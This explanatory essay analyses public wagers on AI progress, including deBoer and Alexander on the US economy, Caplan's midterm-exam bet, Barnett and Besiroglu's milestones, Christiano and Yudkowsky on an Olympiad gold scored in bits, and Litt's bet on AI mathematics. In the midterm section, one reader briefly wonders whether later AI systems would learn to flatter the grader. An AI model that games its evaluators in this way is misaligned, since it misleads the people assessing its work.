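In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer, who thinks people greatly exaggerate AI's importance, offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would still be "normal" three years later. Alexander writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten* and helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Kling quotes deBoer's explanation that he chose the economy because its statistics are "more-or-less objective and measurable", while people can keep changing what they mean by AGI.

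DeBoer listed 17 conditions and would lose if any were false on 14 February 2029. Users of Manifold, a site where people trade on outcomes with play money, soon set up markets on them. The table lists each condition and the chance that traders in Manifold's *Will the US economy still be "normal"* gave it in April 2026. BLS stands for the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Condition | Chance that it holds |
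|---|---|
| Unemployment is at most 18% | 89% |
| At least 68% of people aged 25–54 are in the labour force | 87% |
| No BLS occupational category has lost half its jobs | 71% |
| Real GDP is between 30% below and 35% above its February 2026 level | 86% |
| Productivity has grown by at most 8% in any year and 20% over three years | 78% |
| The S&P 500 share index is between 60% below and 225% above its February 2026 level | 87% |
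| Inflation has averaged between −2% and 18% a year | 89% |
| The median profit margin of Fortune 500 companies is between 2% and 35% | 88% |
| The five largest companies make up at most 65% of the S&P 500's value | 91% |
| Employment in professional and business services has fallen by at most 35% | 87% |
| Total employment of software developers, accountants, lawyers, consultants and writers has fallen by at most 45% | 85% |
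| Real median pay in computer and mathematical jobs has fallen by at most 60% | 92% |
| Graduates earn at least 30% more than people who only finished high school | 87% |
| The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, is below 0.60 | 92% |
| The top 1% receive less than 35% of income | 85% |
| The top 0.1% own less than 30% of wealth | 87% |
| Median household income has fallen by at most 40% relative to the mean | 89% |

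Most of these limits are very wide. The US has not had 18 percent unemployment since the Great Depression, and GDP could grow by 10 percent a year for three years without passing its limit. The productivity limit is tighter, at about 6 percent a year if growth is steady, so in a boom deBoer would probably lose on productivity first.

The bet is riskier for deBoer than any single limit suggests, because he needs all 17 conditions to hold. If each has a 97 percent chance and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is:

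0.97^17 ≈ 0.60

The conditions are not independent, since a crash that put 18 percent of people out of work would probably break several other conditions too. At the extreme, suppose an upheaval that would break every condition has a 3 percent chance of happening, and nothing else could break any of them. Each condition still has a 97 percent chance of holding, and so does the whole set. A case between this and full independence is more realistic. If an upheaval has a 2 percent chance, and each condition separately has a 1 percent chance of failing without one, deBoer wins about 83 percent of the time.

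If the 17 conditions in the table were independent, the chance that all of them hold would be about 8 percent. The chance cannot exceed 71 percent, the figure for the least likely condition. In February, traders in Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* put deBoer's chance of winning at 61 percent, which suggests that they thought the conditions were closely linked.

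The condition on occupational categories is the weakest, because deBoer did not say how large a category had to be. The bureau has about two dozen major groups and more than 800 detailed occupations. A major group seems very unlikely to lose half its jobs in three years, but one trader pointed out that interpreters and translators, who have their own detailed category, are already vulnerable to AI. On LessWrong, zeshen sided with deBoer on every condition except this one. If each of 800 occupations had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of losing half its jobs, deBoer would have only a 45 percent chance of meeting the condition, so he could lose in an economy that almost anyone would call normal. He could also lose because of a war or a financial crisis, since none of the conditions mentions AI.

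Alexander did not accept the three-year bet. In his reply, quoted in Precariat Musings' *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off* (2026), he said that his median date for AGI was in the early 2030s and that such large economic effects might take a few more years. He offered to make the same bet for 2036.

DeBoer called this a motte-and-bailey, in which someone makes an extravagant claim and retreats to a more modest one when challenged. According to TBPN Digest's *Writer Fredrik deBoer bets against AI economic apocalypse* (2026), he thought people who really believed the predictions of mass job losses should find it easy to bet on 18 percent unemployment. Neither man has accepted the other's offer.

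The charge doesn't fit Alexander well. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, published in June 2026, he defined AGI as AI that could do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs and gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2034. He also gave a 25 percent chance that AI would actually be doing half of those jobs within three years of AGI. If the two are independent, the chance of both AGI by 2027 and adoption that fast is about 6 percent. AI could break one of deBoer's conditions with much less disruption than that, but Alexander still had good reason to want more time. When *AI 2027* came out, he had said he expected slower progress than it describes.

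A 2025 forecast by Alexander, which Taylor quotes, gives deBoer's complaint some support. Alexander said that AI would be able to replace more than half of humans within five years. But even that forecast runs to 2030, a year after deBoer's deadline, and it concerns what AI could do rather than what employers would have done with it.

### Boom or collapse

Holden Karnofsky's bet with Caplan uses one economic measure instead of 17. Caplan writes in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* that Karnofsky suspects AI will change the world economy dramatically but hasn't decided whether the change will be good or bad. Caplan expects AI to be like electricity or the internet, which took decades to have their full effect.

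Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to the end of 2044, real gross world product (the world's total output, after inflation) is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise, Caplan wins $1,000. The payment rises with consumer-price inflation. They probably made the bet in late 2024 or in 2025, given its 2024 baseline and twenty-year term.

World output would have to grow by about 7.2 percent a year to quadruple in twenty years. At 3 percent a year, it would reach only 1.8 times its 2024 level. Karnofsky believes his side would have lost in every earlier twenty-year period.

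A single bet that wins on either outcome suits someone who is confident that the future will be strange but unsure how. Suppose Karnofsky gave a boom of this size a 12 percent chance and a collapse an 8 percent chance. His break-even probability at these odds is about 17 percent, so he would refuse a separate bet on either outcome. He would accept the combined bet, because the two outcomes together have a 20 percent chance.

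A prize is worth less in a boom, but the bet partly makes up for this by also covering a collapse, when the same $5,000 would be worth more to a survivor. In the worst collapses, however, the winner would collect nothing, because no money changes hands if either man dies or becomes incapacitated before the result is clear. The bet would still have an official winner.

The Moll–MacAskill growth bet relies on published statistics, but Caplan and Karnofsky agreed to use true output for theirs, even where official figures miss it. Karnofsky's example was AI systems that produce huge amounts of goods for their own purposes, without enriching or attacking humans. Statisticians might leave out this output because the systems belong to no country, but Caplan, who judges the bet himself, has promised to count it.

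The terms include no special rule for a near miss, and one reader joked that output might reach only 3.99 times its 2024 level. But Karnofsky wins if Caplan finds it "plausible" that output reached four times that level, so an honest judge would give him the benefit of the doubt.

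## Judging, settling and conceding bets on AI abilities

Caplan is both a bettor and the judge in his exam bet with Barnett. Mathematician Daniel Litt had the same two roles in a bet on whether AI could do research in his own field. Both men set tests they expected AI to fail for years, but soon changed their minds.

### Caplan's midterms

In January 2023 Caplan gave ChatGPT his latest labour economics midterm, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. That was worse than he had expected, although he already thought at least 95 percent of new technologies promised far more than they delivered. Barnett, in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, recalled thinking that a D was remarkable progress, because ten years earlier computers could barely make sense of English. He offered Caplan a bet.

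Caplan published the terms of his bet with Barnett in *AI Bet!*. By 30 January 2029, he will give his six most recent midterms to an AI that Barnett chooses and grade its answers as if a student had written them. The AI gets one attempt at each exam. Barnett wins $500 if it earns at least an A− on five of the six, and otherwise Caplan wins $500. Barnett paid his $500 at the start. The terms don't explicitly require Caplan to return this money as well if he loses, but Barnett could not make a profit without getting it back.

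If the AI has a chance q of an A on each exam, and the results are independent, Barnett's chance of winning is:

6q⁵(1 − q) + q⁶

Caplan later said he had expected an even mix of As and Bs by 2029. If the AI had a 50 percent chance of an A on each exam, Barnett would win only 11 percent of the time, so an even-money bet looked excellent for Caplan. Raising the chance of an A to 90 percent would raise Barnett's chance of winning to 89 percent.

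OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Barnett tried it on the same midterm. He imitated Caplan's strict grading and gave it a 66; 60 was enough for an A. A reader then ran the exam again for Caplan, who reports in *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A* that he gave GPT-4 a 73, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class.

The two men were grading different answers. On a question about credit markets, GPT-4 answered "true" in Barnett's run and got full marks, but "false" in Caplan's run and got four out of ten. Under the terms, Barnett could lose an exam because of a single unlucky run. But Caplan gave the higher total, so there is no sign that he marked harshly to protect his money or his winning streak.

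At first Caplan thought OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on his blog post about the exam, which would have made the test worthless. Knowledgeable friends assured him that the training data was no newer than before. To check, he gave GPT-4 a midterm from a course he had never taught before, so there were no earlier exams of his to learn from. GPT-4 scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, as Caplan reported on 3 April in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (2023). This is good evidence that GPT-4 had not memorised the answers, although it could still have learned Caplan's opinions from his books and posts.

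Some readers objected to the grading. One question asked whether an effective altruist should pay for a universal basic income, or for an experiment with one. Caplan took off five of the 15 points, partly because GPT-4 had missed what he called the real point of an experiment, which was to convince supporters that the policy was misguided. One reader said Caplan was docking points for disagreeing with his politics. Another wondered whether later AI systems would learn to flatter the grader.

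The bet's appeals process could not fix a grade like that one. Barnett can appeal to Tabarrok, or to another economist both men accept, who can throw out an exam and replace it with the next most recent one but cannot raise a mark. If the economist throws out more than four exams, the bet is cancelled and Barnett gets his $500 back.

After the first A, Caplan wrote that base rates had failed him, but he refused to concede because he thought he still had a 10 to 15 percent chance of winning by luck and because inflation was reducing the real value of what he would owe. After the second A, he compared himself to the apostle Thomas, who believed in the resurrection only when he could touch the wounds. He has since written that he will probably lose, but he has not conceded, and the bet is still open.

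Barnett has little reason to hurry either, because the AI he chooses gets only one attempt at each exam and the available systems will keep improving until 2029.

### Seven milestones

Nine months before he bet on fast progress against Caplan, Barnett had bet on slow progress. In April 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI researcher, responded to a post warning that very powerful AI might be only a few years away. They offered even odds that no more than one of seven things would happen by 1 January 2026, with a longer version at 3 to 1 that ran to 2030. The list, which also appears in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, was:

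- AI scores above 80 percent on every task in MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects
- a lab trains one model with more than 10³⁰ calculations, or with hardware that would cost $1 billion to rent
- AI scores above 90 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator
- AI solves more than 80 percent of the hardest programming problems in a benchmark called APPS
- AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad
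- a robot washes dishes and puts them away without breaking any, at close to human speed
- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles

One complaint was that the odds Barnett and Besiroglu offered did not contradict the post they were answering. Someone who gives short timelines a 35 percent chance may be very alarmed, but should still turn down a bet on them at even odds. Refusing the bet would therefore not have shown that the alarm was insincere.

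Nathan Helm-Burger and Tomás B. took the bet. A third person believed he had accepted it by leaving a comment, and mentioned this a year later. Barnett told him there had been no bet with him, since Barnett and Besiroglu had followed up only with the other two.

The list was riskier for Barnett and Besiroglu than it looked. If the seven milestones were independent and equally likely, the bet was worth making only if each had less than about a 23 percent chance of being met. At 30 percent each, the pair would win only a third of the time. Correlation could help them, because AI progress might be slow on everything at once. When Barnett later went through the weaknesses of each milestone, a commenter argued that, for this reason, seven weak tests do not add up to a certain loss.

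Barnett conceded in March 2023. He did not think he had lost yet, but he thought he very probably would, and that a win would be on a technicality and not very interesting. For example, GPT-4 averaged 86.4 percent on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80 percent on each of the 57 tasks. One of the pair explained on Manifold that his timelines had been too long and that he had not thought carefully about the milestones. Past trends already implied that they would lose unless progress slowed down a lot.

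Barnett conceded without asking Besiroglu to join him, and Besiroglu did not concede until December. Both paid. One of the winners, who would have preferred to lose, accepted the money on condition that he could return it if the world turned out "unexpectedly in our favor", and promised to spend it on equipment for AI safety research.

The pair would probably have lost on the original date too. In 2024 OpenAI's o1 model scored above 90 percent on a 500-problem sample of MATH, and in July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad. A strict judge could have required results on the whole of MATH, or Olympiad proofs that a computer could check, but the early concession avoided that dispute. In February 2025, traders on Manifold gave the pair a 2 percent chance of winning the 2030 version, compared with 7 percent for Caplan in the exam bet.

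### One bit of credit

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, argued with Yudkowsky for years about how suddenly AI would improve. In late 2021 they looked for something to bet on and found very little that would be decided in time. Christiano suggested a bet on four consecutive years of economic growth above 10 percent before 2045. Yudkowsky could have won only when the world was too close to ending for four such years to happen, which Christiano admitted was unsatisfying.

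Christiano and Yudkowsky found a testable disagreement in the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance that an AI would win gold by 2025, under the contestants' time limits, at 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it at 16 percent or more. They staked no money, and Christiano proposed to score the forecasts in bits.

Under this rule, a forecaster gains one bit on a rival for each doubling of the probability they gave to what actually happened. Christiano counted Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16 percent. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain:

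log₂(0.16/0.08) = 1 bit

If none did, Christiano would gain:

log₂(0.92/0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits

The asymmetry is fair, because both men thought a gold medal unlikely. Yudkowsky could expect to gain about 0.05 bits if his 16 percent was correct (0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13), and Christiano about 0.04 if his 8 percent was correct, so each had a reason to accept, as in a bet for money. With a forecast of 50 percent, Yudkowsky would have gained 2.6 bits from a gold medal but lost 0.9 without one. Christiano invited him to raise his forecast in public, but the score still used 16 percent.

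Christiano first suggested that if an AI won a gold medal, someone who had trusted him and Yudkowsky equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much. A commenter thought this was far too strong, since neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano largely agreed and moved the suggestion to a footnote.

It was also unclear what a gold medal would measure. A contestant can often win gold by solving five of the six problems, and some Olympiad problems are much easier for machines than for people. Most geometry problems, for example, can be turned into algebra and solved by brute force. One commenter, who had served on the jury of a similar competition, said a specialised program might have scored 35 out of 42 points on the 2015 paper with no hope of solving the last problem. Christiano was more confident that AI would fail to solve the hardest problem, and put its chance of success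 under the same conditions at less than 4 percent.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, missing only the sixth, which was the hardest. Each scored 35 points, exactly the cut-off for gold. The Olympiad's own coordinators graded the Google DeepMind system's answers, while OpenAI had former medallists grade its system's.

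One reader thought the announcement came close to a win for Yudkowsky but did not yet meet the terms, and another thought it qualified. Yudkowsky gets his one bit on the main forecast. Christiano had said in advance that he would change his mind somewhat less if an AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, which is what happened. Yudkowsky had not given a probability for the hardest problem, so that question could not be scored.

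One bit is weak evidence. Even under the original rule, someone who had trusted Christiano four times as much as Yudkowsky should still trust him twice as much. A forecaster who gives an event a 16 percent chance also thinks it probably won't happen.

### A paper good enough for the *Annals*

Litt, a number theorist and algebraic geometer at the University of Toronto, was impressed by the Olympiad results but cautious about what they meant. In a comment quoted by Willison (2025), he noted that contestants spend an average of an hour and a half per problem, while good research takes months or years. He said the results did not clearly mean that AI would soon prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

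Litt had already bet on this view. In March 2025 he mocked predictions about AI in a post on X ("When you want to smell a flower it'll smell for you"), and Besiroglu, who by then expected fast progress, proposed a bet. According to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI's math skills*, Besiroglu put up $250 and Litt $750, so Litt needed to be at least 75 percent sure of winning to expect to break even.

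To pass the test set out in *Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025), the best AI models must be able by March 2030 to write number theory papers as good as those published in 2025 by the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top journal in the field. They must do original research without detailed guidance, and may use up to $100,000 of computing per paper. Litt, who is also the judge, intended that limit as a rough estimate of what it costs to have a top mathematician write such a paper.

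Litt explained in the comments on Besiroglu's page how he would judge the bet. A single paper would not normally be enough, because the bet was about a repeatable ability, but a proof of the Riemann hypothesis "or something" would settle it if the AI worked autonomously. He was unsure how to rule if AI could write excellent papers in some parts of number theory but not others, and said he would lean towards giving Besiroglu the win if the situation was unclear. This is a sensible rule because Litt was judging a bet in which he had money at stake.

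A trader raised the harder problem that companies might claim an AI worked alone when people had secretly guided it, because they can make a great deal of money by appearing to have achieved such a result. Litt could judge a paper's quality by reading it, but he would have to trust somebody else about how it was written.

By February 2026, Daniel Litt expected to lose his bet. In an essay excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math*, he wrote that he had misjudged even the models that already existed. He doubted that any part of mathematical research would always be beyond AI, but he didn't yet know how well models could find analogies or ask the right questions.

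In May an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers said he would have accepted the paper for the *Annals* "without any hesitation" if a person had submitted it. The bet required work of that quality, but this was only one result, and it was in geometry.

On 1 August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, with results from its Astra model on ten long-standing problems. The computing for all ten solutions would have cost customers about $2,000, according to the announcement, which Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. That figure excludes failed attempts on other problems, and OpenAI did not say how many there were. If 99 out of 100 attempts had failed, and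 each attempt had cost the same, each success would still have cost only about $20,000, a fifth of the limit in the bet.

Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI had no control group. The mathematician Levent Alpöge had given the same ten problems to Anthropic's Fable model, which solved half of them within a day, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Marcus took this as proof that OpenAI had fooled people about Astra. His objection may be fair against claims that Astra was far ahead of other models, but Fable's result helps Besiroglu's side of the bet, which was about the best models in general. The ability is more clearly repeatable if two companies' systems have it.

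Litt conceded within days. He told Be Giant that AI had not yet met the terms but that he expected it to very soon. He had misjudged both the speed of progress and what success would look like. He had assumed that an AI able to write one *Annals* paper could write any of them. Instead, the models did excellent work in "a fairly small sliver" of mathematics. They still lacked many human skills but made up for them with others that no human has, such as knowing almost all of the literature.

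This was the unclear case he had worried about in 2025, and he decided it against himself. He could have waited until 2030 and argued about which parts of number theory counted.

Zvi (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the hypothesis in November and that the community behind the proof checker Lean verified the result. A week earlier, forecasters had expected a proof around 2035. Yudkowsky pointed out that people had for decades named this problem in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI, so nobody could say that AI had merely solved a famous problem that happened to suit it. If Litt had not conceded, he would have had to decide how much of the proof was Alpöge's, because his exception covered only an AI working autonomously.

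### A bet on a crash

A bet on the AI industry itself runs until the end of December 2026. Remmelt Ellen, an AI safety organiser, staked $5,000 against $25,000 from Marcus Abramovitch that the AI market would crash by then. At those stakes, Ellen would break even on average if the probability of a crash were 5/30, or about 17 percent. The terms use revenue thresholds, so the bet tests whether customers keep paying for AI. Investors could lose a lot of money if share prices fell, even while the companies' sales continued to grow.
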